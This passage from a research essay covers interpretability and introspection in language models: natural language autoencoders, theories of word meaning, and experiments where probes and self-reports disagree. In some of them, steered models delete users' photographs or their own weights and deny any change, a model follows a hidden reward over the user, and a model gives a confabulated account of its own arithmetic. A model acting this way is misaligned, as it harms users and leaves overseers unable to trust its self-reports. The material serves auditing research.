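That leaves 20% to 40% of the variance unexplained. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so an autoencoder could in principle reach an FVE of 0.8 and still completely miss a part of that size.

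The loss doesn't require the description to be readable, so the verbalizer could write gibberish as long as the reconstructor learned to decode it. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a warm start. They cut off passages of text at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to summarise what a language model would need to be "thinking about" there to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, so a summary of the preceding text contains much of the information needed to reconstruct the activations.

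The reinforcement learning that followed included a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The verbalizer can still improve its descriptions, but the penalty discourages changes that make them look very different from the summaries.

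The precautions seem to have worked. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French, the FVE fell only slightly. A private code would probably not have survived translation, so the reconstructor probably relied mostly on the words' ordinary meanings.

However, many of the descriptions contain confabulation, or invented detail. One description of an activation from a poem mentioned the line "Here is a verse that's short and sweet", which was not in the prompt. Another description, of an activation from a text about Korean historical records, named a specific source that the text had not mentioned. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training,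 even as reconstruction improved. These checks cover only claims about the text. Claims about what the model is thinking are much harder to check, and we don't know whether they are wrong more or less often.

### Does the verbalizer describe the activation or the text?

A verbalizer could produce a plausible description by guessing the text behind an activation and summarising it. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with models trained to hide a secret word. They used three versions of each of four base models, one hiding "moon", one "ship" and one "snow", and gave all three the same prompts, which contained none of these words. The verbalizers were trained only on the original base models.

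The descriptions named the version's own secret word at 12% to 25% of the positions in the prompt, and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. Since the text was identical, the difference must have come from the activations. The researchers knew each version's secret word from how it was trained, so the result does not depend on an automated label.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) added and subtracted activation vectors for words and had verbalizers describe the results. In the classic example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should be close to the vector for "queen". They tested about 30,000 such combinations. With activations taken at the words themselves, the description contained the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never contained the subtracted one. Even in cases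 where the activation for the added word (the equivalent of "woman") had never produced the expected word on its own, the combination produced it 77% to 82% of the time. No single text had produced the combined vector, so there was no source text for the verbalizer to recover.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions depend on the vectors, but they are limited to single words. A description can contain "queen" because of the vector and still be wrong about what the model is doing with the concept.

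### Identifying a state without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to pick out an activation, not that the description is true of it. They imagine a description that mentions words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the mention of those words is enough for the reconstruction, we could delete the claim about softening bad news, or replace it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without making the reconstruction worse.

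The replacement would probably change the reconstruction a little. Šekrst and Geld accept this, but point out that the score would change because the reconstructed vector had moved, not because the claim was false. A false claim that kept the vector in the right place would score as well as a true one. They compare the description to a witness's account that is good enough to pick a suspect out of a lineup but doesn't cover what the suspect did.

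The training of these autoencoders supports the argument. In early runs without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as the fraction of variance explained (FVE) rose. The descriptions now sound like explanations largely because the summaries used in the warm start did, and the penalty keeps them that way.

One result seems to count against the objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Šekrst and Geld reply that false claims related to the text also mattered more than unrelated ones. They would expect both results if the reconstructor responds to how closely a claim relates to the text, since true claims tend to be closest. The effects were noisy, and every claim in the test was about the text rather than what the model was doing.

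How serious the objection is depends partly on the theory of content. Šekrst and Geld count an explanation as faithful if it assigns a state the role that the state actually plays. On a theory that bases content on information, though, a description that identifies a state by its normal cause already gives much of the state's content. "Korean history" might then be a correct description whether or not it explains anything. The objection is far more serious for claims about intentions. "The text contains a polite lie" and "the assistant is planning a polite lie" share most of their words, and a reconstructor might well turn them into similar activations, but an auditor would care a great deal which was true.

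### Testing a description by editing it

The best reply comes from experiments in which researchers edited a description and used the result to steer the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model normally ends with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the descriptions already mentioned a rabbit.

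The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, along with "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and took the difference between the two results:

Δ = â(edited) − â(original)

They then added a scaled version of Δ to the model's activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The steering worked only about half the time, and some verses were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

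This tests what the state does, because if the description is right, changing the state should change the rhyme. But a vector made from the word "mouse" might make the model say "mouse" whatever the original state was about. The researchers therefore tried an edit that did not name the new answer. In the prompt, the user asked for an odd number, but the system instructions revealed a reward for even ones. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers much more often. Random vectors had less effect. The behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public service.

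Šekrst and Geld accept these results but deny that they justify the training criterion. In their view, the edited word directed the reconstructor to a different region, and the steering, rather than the reconstruction score, showed that this region matters to the model's behaviour. They add that the model may have responded to Δ much as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The state could then be a belief, a record of the instructions or just a tendency to produce certain numbers.

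They seem to be right about the score, though the experiments give some reason to trust the particular descriptions that passed. A further control would help answer their point about Δ: researchers could add the same vector at a token where the description did not mention a reward. If the model switched to odd numbers just as often, the effect would come from the new content in the vector and would be little evidence about the state the verbalizer described.

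Šekrst and Geld propose routinely checking claims by editing them. If changing a claim does not alter the reconstruction, the reconstruction score does not support that claim, and researchers should mark it as unverified. If the reconstruction does change, they can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts.

To test the disputed direction, researchers could change "mislead the user" to "spare the user's feelings" in the verbalizer's description. If steering with the difference made the model more tactful but its answer still contained the falsehood, that would be evidence against the claim that the state's role was to mislead.

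## What the words in a model's report mean

When a model says that it is being polite, its report can be true or false only if "polite" means something when the model uses it. The report is useful to us only if the word means the same thing when we use it. Neither is obvious, because the model learned the word from text alone. But people also use many words while knowing very little about what they stand for, and many philosophers think those words get their meaning from how other people use them. If the same is true of models, their reports make definite claims about their states, though the claims could still be false.

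### Borrowing a meaning from other people

Many people buy and wear gold rings but cannot tell gold from a good imitation. Jewellers and chemists can, and the rest of us rely on them when we use the word "gold". Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. An ordinary speaker has to know something about gold, perhaps that it is a yellow precious metal, but only the community as a whole needs a reliable way to recognise it.

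Burge's 1979 case about thoughts concerns a patient who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, for instance that it affects his wrists and fingers. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor explains that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh. It seems natural to say that he had a false belief about arthritis.

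Burge then imagined the same patient, with the same bodily history and sensations, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, including the one in his thigh. "I have arthritis in my thigh" is true in that community. Burge held that the belief it expresses isn't about arthritis, because the community's word stands for something else. The patient is internally the same in both cases, so the difference in what he believes must come from how other people use the word.

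One reply is that the first patient had a private notion covering both joints and thighs, and was wrong only about which word to use for it. Burge answered that the patient accepts the correction as news about his illness and does not protest that he was using the word in his own sense.

### The case that models inherit public meaning

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this tradition to language models. In their example, Luke has never heard of the mathematician Peano until he reads a one-sentence article claiming that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, which Gödel actually did. Luke texts the claim to a friend. He has said something false about Peano, so his word refers to Peano, even though his only substantial belief about Peano fits Gödel instead. By contrast, ants that happened to leave a trail in the shape of the same sentence wouldn't have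 said anything.

Like Bender and Koller's octopus, a language model learns only from strings of symbols. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that these strings have histories, which connect the name "Peano" to Peano whether or not the person using it knows them. Luke is mistaken about the history of his own word, but it still refers. In their view, whether a model's words refer depends on whether its use of them is connected in the right way to the community's use. They take models' fairly ordinary conversation as some evidence that it is, but don't claim to have proved it.

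Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, asks what the right connection is, assuming that models have no mental states. In Kripke's theory of names, the connection is each new speaker's intention to keep using the name for the same person. If I hear "Napoleon" and decide to give the name to my pet aardvark, my use of it doesn't refer to the man. Koch argues that this intention serves to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. People need it only when they learn the name. After that, they mostly use the name without thinking about reference, and it is enough that they don't decide to use it differently. Koch argues that training also keeps a model's uses in line with earlier ones, because it produces a system that uses words as they are used in the training text.

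Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, ask whether models could produce meaningful text if they only passed on what people have written, as libraries and photocopiers do. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare even if someone copied it by accident. But models also write new sentences. Suppose a program copies single words at random from its training text. Each word might still refer, but if the program happened to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a fluke, like letters formed by wind blowing sand.

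A slightly better program takes that sentence and replaces the name with another. The result, "Plato was born in 1564", is new and false but meaningful, because the program reliably keeps the structure of the original. Lederman and Mahowald think language models do something similar on a much larger scale. The models' output is intelligible because their training text was, and a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

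This account doesn't easily explain names that a model invents. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up a name for the person and describe them. It described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is presumably Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited the reference if nobody had called him that. One solution is that the model has intentions of its own. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if assuming that it has them explains its behaviour well. The theory doesn't require consciousness or any particular internal state, so some interpretationists may already be willing to credit models with intentions.

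### Does reference require an intention?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, a 2025 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, Ostertag argues that a word's history isn't enough to fix its reference. The history of "water" on Earth involves H₂O, which helps explain why the word doesn't refer to the XYZ on Twin Earth. But wherever there was H₂O there was also oxygen, so the same history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Appealing to experts doesn't easily solve this problem, because chemists count different things as water in different experiments, and ordinary speakers would have to defer to exactly the right uses.

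This is a good objection to history as a complete theory of reference, but it is less damaging to the claim that models borrow reference from us. Something must have made "water" refer to H₂O and not to oxygen for humans, and a model that borrows the word would borrow that reference. Ostertag's other point, that Kripke himself made an intention part of borrowing, is more serious. Ostertag accepts that models' words could refer if models had suitable intentions, or if deference to other speakers were unnecessary, but he doubts both. Koch answers that the intention matters only for what it achieves, and that training can achieve the same thing.

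Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, hold that speakers need intentions far more often than this. Suppose Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention settled which kind of bat she was talking about. If a model produced the sentence without any such intention, nothing would settle which kind of bat the sentence was about.

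They extend the argument to all words, because any string of letters could mean something else under different conventions. For example, "boot" means footwear in Canada but can also mean part of a car in Britain. The intentions their argument requires can be implicit. Sita's intention consists in her concept of the animal, rather than her concept of the equipment, leading her to say "bat".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even implicit intentions, partly on the grounds that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the text is about animals or sport. That is true only of the token's initial vector, which later layers revise. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work by Coenen and colleagues, who found that BERT's vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. If a state from the animal cluster leads a model to write "bat", that state looks quite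 similar to Sita's implicit intention.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye would reply that we could interpret the vectors in many ways, and that the network has no information about whether its tokens stand for words or amino acids. But we could also interpret Sita's neurons in many ways. Her advantage is presumably that she has seen bats, and the externalists dispute whether a model needs anything like that.

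They also object to Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models are sensitive to intelligibility. They imagine a community that speaks English\*, which has the same syntax as English but very different meanings. As in the Twin Earth version of the deception case, training on either community's texts could produce the same network. But speakers of English\* would understand their own texts, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible.

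Models' reports might be useful even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right. They say that we give a model's output "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and that we can gain knowledge this way. On their view, "I feel uncertain" would be neither true nor false when a model produced it. Researchers could still treat it like an instrument reading and find out which internal states occur with it.

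### Words that aren't names

Even if causal chains explain how names refer, most words are not names. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, point out that no person or substance stands at the end of the chain for "democracy" or "love". They think such words trace back to concepts, which organise information from sources such as cognitive and bodily states. Words like "here" and "I" need a speaker situated somewhere. Baggio and Murphy also reject the wider externalist picture, and say that people, rather than words by themselves, refer to things.

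They still want to call a model's false biography of Peano false, without leaving that judgment entirely to its readers. So they suggest that a model's text can be about a subject without referring to it.

Koch extends his argument to some of these words. He thinks people can introduce a word such as "money" by pointing to examples, and that the word then applies to whatever is of the same type. Burge's argument depends on a community having standards for using a word correctly, rather than on names, and he thought it would work just as well with abstract nouns. "Democracy" arguably has such standards, even though people disagree about them.

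"I feel uncertain" is harder to interpret. "I" might refer to the network, to this one conversation, or to the character the network is playing. "Feel" got its meaning from creatures with bodies. "Uncertain" has an everyday use and a technical one in statistics, and a model has learned from both. In a 2023 preprint, Mandelkern and Linzen concede that belonging to many speech communities might make a model's reference quite indeterminate, though they add that people have the same problem on a smaller scale. Perhaps we can say only that "uncertain" in a model's report has roughly its public meaning unless there is evidence to the contrary.

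### The word and the state

The public meaning of the words in a report determines what would make the report true, but the report can still be false. Burge's patient believed he had arthritis in his thigh. He was wrong because his community fixed the meaning of "arthritis", and the word applies only to joints.

For a multiple-choice question, researchers can measure something close to a model's uncertainty. If the model gives the possible answers probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the entropy is

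H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ)

If a model gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is 2 bits. If it gives one answer 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. "Certain" doesn't mean "low entropy" in English, and a model might favour answer B only because it is biased towards that letter. But if the model also keeps the same answer when researchers reorder the options and reword the question, it would be odd to call it uncertain.

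Two hypothetical models both output "I feel uncertain" when a user asks about the right dose of a drug. Each gives one answer a probability of 0.97.

The first model's trainers rewarded cautious answers to medical questions, so it learned to say that it was uncertain whenever medicine came up. On other topics it uses the word "uncertain" as everyone does. The word therefore keeps its public meaning in the model's medical reports, and those reports are false, like the patient's claim about his thigh.

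Further training has given the word "uncertain" a different use in the second model. The model calls itself uncertain whenever it is in a state that makes it likely to refuse, whatever the topic and however sure it is of the answer. The word therefore means something like "close to refusing", and the model's report is true in that sense. This usage is private only in that the community doesn't share it, and anyone who studied the model could learn it.

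The second case is far-fetched but possible. Koch notes that developers could train a system to depart from human usage, and "Marion Starlight" suggests that a model can take up a new name within a single conversation. Usage can also drift without anyone intending it. The standard example is "Madagascar", which originally named part of the African mainland and came to name the island through a misunderstanding.

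An externalist could argue that the second model's word keeps its public meaning, so its report is false too. Burge took this view of his patient. But the patient misapplied a word in one respect and was willing to be corrected, whereas the second model applies its word by a different rule altogether. I doubt there is a sharp line between the two. The public reading would mislead an auditor in either case, but someone who had worked out the second model's usage could learn from its reports when it was close to refusing.

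### Telling a mistake from a private usage

Researchers can't always separate these cases by recording when a model says the word. If questions about doses are also the ones that bring the second model close to refusing, both models will call themselves uncertain on the same occasions. Researchers learn more by trying the word in situations where only one of the two usages applies.

| Test | Public meaning, misapplied | Private usage |
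|---|---|---|
| Ask for the result of tomorrow's coin toss | Calls itself uncertain | Does not, since it isn't close to refusing |
| Make a non-medical request that it will probably refuse | Has no special reason to call itself uncertain | Calls itself uncertain |
| Tell it, "I feel uncertain about this recipe" | Takes the user to be in doubt | May take the user to be unwilling |

The last test works only if the model also applies its private usage to other people. A model might use "uncertain" in the ordinary way about users but in its own way about itself. It would then seem to use the word normally if researchers asked it only about users or for a definition.

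Researchers could compare activations to test whether a model uses "uncertain" in a private sense when it describes itself. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that someone who had learned the name "Peano" and later gave it to her pet aardvark would need a second concept for the new use. A second sense of "uncertain" might similarly appear as a separate cluster of vectors, with one cluster for the model's statements about itself and another for its statements about people. The vectors might also differ just because self-reports occur in a different sort of sentence. Researchers could check this by making the same comparison for a word with no suspected private use, such as "French".

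Researchers could also test the models by correcting them. They could show each model that it had given the same answer in 97 of 100 attempts, and explain that people would call this being certain. The first model should then withdraw its report, as Burge's patient did, but the second would have no reason to, because the evidence doesn't bear on what it meant. Chatbots often agree with whatever a user tells them, so researchers would also need to try a false correction, such as that only weather forecasters can be uncertain. If the model accepted that too, its agreement with the true correction would show very little.

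Researchers could also use steering to strengthen the state that leads to refusal while keeping the probabilities of the answers the same. If the second model then starts to call itself uncertain on harmless topics, that supports the private reading. The result would be less clear if the first model did the same, since its habit of caution might depend on the same state. A model might also say "I feel uncertain" in every test, whatever its state. The phrase would then be just a habit, with no private usage to discover.

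### When a label and a report share a word

External labels are English phrases too, so they raise the same problems. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the labels that language models write are strictly meaningless, at least until a researcher adopts them. More importantly, even a label with a clear public meaning can describe the feature incorrectly.

Suppose a feature is active on "perhaps", "may" and "it remains unclear", and an automated labeller labels it "uncertainty". While the feature is active, the model reports feeling uncertain. The feature might still respond only to the cautious style of scientific papers. The labeller and the model both learned from texts in which that style and the word "uncertain" often occur together, so they could easily make the same mistake, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources.

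Researchers could test whether a feature is correctly labeled "uncertainty" by giving the model a well-established fact in cautious prose and a wild guess in blunt prose. If the feature is active only for the fact, the label is wrong. The model's report would also be wrong if the model gave the fact a probability of 0.97 and still said that it was uncertain.

A label and a report can also use different words and be about equally accurate. The disputed direction might be active on anything a speaker says mainly to please the listener, whether or not it is true. English has no single word for that. "Deception" would leave out sincere compliments, and "politeness" would leave out lies told to win someone's trust. Both words would roughly describe the same state, and the researchers and the model could each be using their word in its usual sense.

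## Experiments in which probe and report disagree

Several studies have measured a model's internal state and its report on the same trials. In some of them, the report almost completely fails to reflect the state, so the conflict between label and report is not just a difference in wording.

### An injected pain state

Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found a direction in open-weight language models that separates descriptions of pain from descriptions of sadness, fear and other unpleasant states. Adding this direction to the activations of fine-tuned models made the models far more likely to press buttons described as deleting a user's photographs or the model's own weights. In *All Quiet on the Neural Front*, Ferrara (2026) asked whether models can report this state. Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B, and also tested the two Qwen models with an adapter, a small set of extra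 weights that removes their trained habit of denying that they have feelings.

Ferrara added the pain direction while a model read a neutral task and wrote its answer. Ferrara then asked the model about its state in a new message, and the model chose from pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing. The question had three wordings, one of which simply asked how the model felt.

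Some control trials had no injection, and others used random directions that disrupted the output as much as the pain direction did. In the most important control, which was text-only, the model was given the answer it had written under the pain direction, but the direction was no longer in its activations. Steered answers could become self-deprecating, so a model might name pain from the text alone.

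The models almost never named pain. In the two smaller models, with and without the adapter, the rate was zero in 35 of 36 combinations of wording and injection strength. In the remaining combination, Llama named pain in 4 of 120 trials, but also in 3 of 120 when given only the text. Qwen2.5-32B never named pain in 2,880 trials.

A probe that read the activations just before the report did much better, distinguishing pain from sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy, compared with 58% to 77% in the text-only control. Ferrara also trained models to report the injected state, using transcripts whose text was the same in every condition. On new tasks, the 7B and 8B models then named the state correctly every time. But this ability was narrow. In a further experiment, Ferrara trained Qwen2.5-7B on six directions, including pain but not sadness, and the model reported sadness as pain in every trial.

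In these trials the direction was active during the task but not while the model read the question and answered it. Ferrara therefore repeated the experiment with the direction active throughout. At about the strength that Tagliabue and colleagues had used, the models named pain in at most 1.9% of trials. At a higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of its reports about itself, but also in 38.3% of its judgements of a neutral passage by someone else. The pain direction apparently affected whatever the model wrote about emotions. Only Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter named pain reliably more often in reports about itself than in this control, by 2.2 percentage points. With hundreds of comparisons in the study, a few small differences like this would be likely by chance.

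The state affected the models' choices. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain direction injected, in 16% to 29% with a sadness direction, and never without an injection. In a related task, the version without the adapter made 373 harmful choices under the pain direction, but when asked afterwards, it never named pain or reported that anything had changed.

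### Five explanations

At least five things could explain a disagreement like this, and more than one could be true at once:

- No access: information about the state does not reach whatever part of the network produces the report.
- Confabulation: the report is a plausible account with some other source, such as what people usually say in similar situations.
- Unused information: the probe reads a trace in the activations that the network itself never uses.
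- Wrong label: the direction or probe is about something that merely tends to accompany the property it is named after.
- Different questions: the probe and the report are both right, but about different states or about the same state at different times.

Ferrara's pain study rules out the simplest form of the unused-information explanation, because the injected direction changes what the model does. But it does not show that the model uses the trace the probe read just before the report. Ferrara acknowledges that an outside probe might recover a trace the model does not treat as its own state.

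The study also found that keeping the direction active during the question barely changed the result, so a difference in timing is an unlikely explanation. One wording asked what change, if any, the model noticed, and a model that had noticed nothing would be right to answer "nothing". But asking how the model felt did not produce reports of pain either.

The label "pain" is more doubtful. When Ferrara had Llama continue prompts ending in "I feel", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "worthless" but never words for physical pain. The direction might represent something closer to self-reproach, which was not among the options. That could explain why the models did not choose "pain", but not why they so often reported that nothing had changed.

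This leaves lack of access and confabulation. The trained reporters show that the activations contained enough information for a correct answer, but not that the untrained models could use it, because the training could have created that ability. Removing the trained denial of feelings did not help. Under one wording, Qwen2.5-7B with the adapter chose "a pattern with no emotional character" in 90% to 96% of trials, even when Ferrara had injected nothing, so the adapter seems to have replaced one stock answer with another.

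### Information that a probe can read and a model cannot report

Probes can read information that we wouldn't expect a model to use. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed versions of OLMo 3 32B nine short numbered sentences, added a vector to the activations for one of them, and asked the models which one. They also trained a probe to answer the same question from the activations at the last token of the prompt. OLMo's developers have published its weights from many stages of training, so the researchers could track both the probe and the model's answers over training. Random guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

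| Version of OLMo 3 32B | Layer of injection | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion training tokens | 0 | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 0 | 99.1% | 89.6% |
| Released base model | 6 | 83.1% | 37.7% |

Early in training, the probe nearly always identified which sentence had changed, but the model's answers were no better than guesses. The released model answered well when the injection was at layer 0 but much worse when it was at layer 6, so a poor result at one layer doesn't show that a model is generally unable to report such changes.

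Even before training, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time. The network had not yet learned to use any information, so the probe was clearly reading information that the model did not use. The architecture spreads traces of an injection to later tokens whether or not the model uses them.

The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the model, because each probe was trained on 288 labelled trials and the model was given no examples. The study rules out a wrong label as the cause of the disagreement, since the researchers chose which sentence to change, and the probe and the model had to answer the same question. It can't show whether the model lacks access to the information or the network just doesn't use it. Here the two may be nearly the same, because if no later part of the network uses the trace, the part that produces the answer doesn't use it either.

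An earlier study by Ferrara, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), asked for even less. It altered parts of eight models from seven families, all with at most 15 billion parameters, and asked whether anything about their computation had changed. Ferrara measured how well the answers separated altered trials from unaltered ones:

AUROC = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

where s₁ and s₀ are how strongly the model's answers indicate a change in an altered and an unaltered trial. A model that always gives the same answer has a tie every time, so its score is 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5, which is chance. The average over the main set of trials was about 0.5007. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the injections, a probe detected them with accuracies of 75.0% and 95.8%.

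Parts of a model's report can behave differently. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which made that answer useless, but it stated lower confidence when its activations had been altered. The confidence ratings alone scored 0.647. An auditor who recorded only the yes-or-no answer would have missed this evidence that some information about the alteration reached the model's output. A complete lack of access therefore cannot be the explanation for this model.

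This result may not hold for much larger models. Both models in Lederman and Mahowald's study detected many injected concepts, and the smaller had 235 billion parameters.

### Accurate reports without access

A report can also match a state without depending on it. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report signals simple enough to measure exactly, such as the activation of a single neuron at a given word. After ordinary training, the reports closely matched the neurons' actual activations on new text.

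The researchers then replaced a neuron's activation with a different value. If the report depended on the neuron, it should have followed the new value. For neurons in late layers, the report mostly didn't follow it, except at tokens near the end of the text. The models had learned to estimate the activation from something correlated with it. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. In Lindsey's terms, these reports were accurate but not grounded.

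The researchers fixed most of this by adding altered trials to the training and scoring the model's reports in those trials against the values they had put in. The reports then followed both natural and altered activations, and were also more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text. But the models could not report on neurons or layers they had not been trained on.

Tang and colleagues recommend testing both natural and altered values, because a model that does well only on natural values may be using a correlate of the value, and one that does well only on altered values may be detecting anomalies. In the pain study, the text was the same in every condition, so the trained reporters had to base their reports on the injected state. But Ferrara tested them only on injections, so we don't know whether they would name the same state if an ordinary conversation produced it.

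### Judgements about grammar

The experiments above all involve either an injected state or special training. But Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared reports that models had not been trained to give with a state that every language model has, the probability it gives to a sentence. They tested 21 models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on pairs of nearly identical sentences, one grammatical and one not.

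For sentences S₁ and S₂, the model's direct preference is

D = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers also asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable. They calculated its stated preference, M, from the probabilities it gave to the possible answers. When a question presented both sentences, they asked it in both orders and averaged the results, since models often favour whichever option comes first. Suppose a model chooses S₁ with probability 0.6 when it is listed first and 0.5 when it is listed second. The log ratios are log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 and log(0.5/0.5) = 0. M is their average, about 0.20, so half of the apparent preference in the first question was due to the order.

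The models usually identified the grammatical sentence with either method, so they seem to have understood the questions. But the two methods agreed only weakly beyond chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was about 0.25.

Weak agreement doesn't by itself rule out introspection, because a model's stated preferences might still reflect its own probabilities better than any other model's. To test this, Song and colleagues compared each model's stated preferences (M) with the probabilities (D) of every model, including itself. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a copy trained from a different random start.

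A second experiment, in which the models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included sequences of random words, which had no correct answer that all the models could have learned.

Unused information can't explain the disagreement in this study, because a model uses its probabilities to produce text. The study also largely avoids the problem of labels, since log P(S₁) is an exact quantity, although calling it "grammatical knowledge" is an interpretation. Besides a lack of access, the main possible explanation is that the methods answer different questions. A grammatical sentence can still be improbable. Comparing nearly identical sentences reduces this problem, and the word-prediction task reduces it further, but "better" still doesn't mean "more probable". Perhaps the models would do better if asked directly which word they were more likely to write.

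### An account of addition

Some reports describe a process that did not take place. The Anthropic research that traced Claude's route from "Dallas" to "Austin" also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, and the other uses the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum must end in 5. Together these give 95.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools. It said it had added the ones, 6 and 9, to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. The first step has some basis in the circuit, but the researchers found nothing like carrying the 1.

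The labels in this case are unusually well supported. The researchers recorded the features' activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so an unrepresentative sample of sums could not have misled them. They also intervened on one feature, which stood for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. It was active both in sums and when the model predicted the year of a citation from a journal's volume number. When they replaced it with a feature for adding numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The disagreement with the model's own report is therefore unlikely to come from a wrong label or from information the model doesn't use.

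Confabulation would explain the mismatch well. The model learned to explain addition from people's explanations but developed its own method of adding separately during training, and nothing required the two to match. However, "How did you get that?" can also be a request for a method that leads to the answer. Someone who knew by heart that 36 and 59 make 95 might give the same explanation to show that the answer was right. To test this, researchers could ask explicitly about the computation inside the network. They could also disable the path that estimates the size of the sum and see whether the explanation changed. If it didn't, the explanation would have little to do with how the model adds.

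This single example shows that such a mismatch can happen, but not how often. The researchers also describe their circuits as partial accounts of what the model computes.

### When the probe has the wrong label

A probe and a report might also disagree because the probe is mislabeled. Suppose researchers train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model will answer a question correctly, and they label a positive result "the model knows the answer". The probe may have learned only which questions are easy. If so, a positive result when the model reports being unsure doesn't show that the model is underestimating what it knows.

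In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by using one model's activations to predict whether another's answers were correct. On full sets of questions, probes of another model's activations generally did about as well as probes of the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones, so a probe that measured question difficulty would have done well for all of them.

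The researchers then limited the comparison to questions that only one of the two models answered correctly. Probes of a model's own activations now had an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on mathematical questions. The factual advantage increased in deeper layers, which would make sense if it came from what each model remembered.

So a probe that predicts correct answers does pick up information about the particular model, at least for facts, but most of its success may come from information about the question. A report of uncertainty could conflict with such a probe without being wrong. The study did not collect reports from the models, so it doesn't show how often this happens. It does suggest a useful check for any probe of a natural state, which is whether another model's activations would have produced the same reading.

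### A question that changes the state

Even a correct probe and an honest report can disagree if asking for the report changes the state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, recorded conversations with eight models and trained probes for four states: wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity. At each turn, they asked the model to rate one of these states from 0 to 9. They read the probe during the model's previous reply and again just before the model gave its rating.

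The models' ratings were only weakly related to the probe readings taken before the question. Over a conversation, the probe readings for wellbeing, interest and focus fell while the models' ratings of the same states rose. Among the combinations of model and state with a clear positive relationship, readings taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, compared with 13.6% for readings taken after it.

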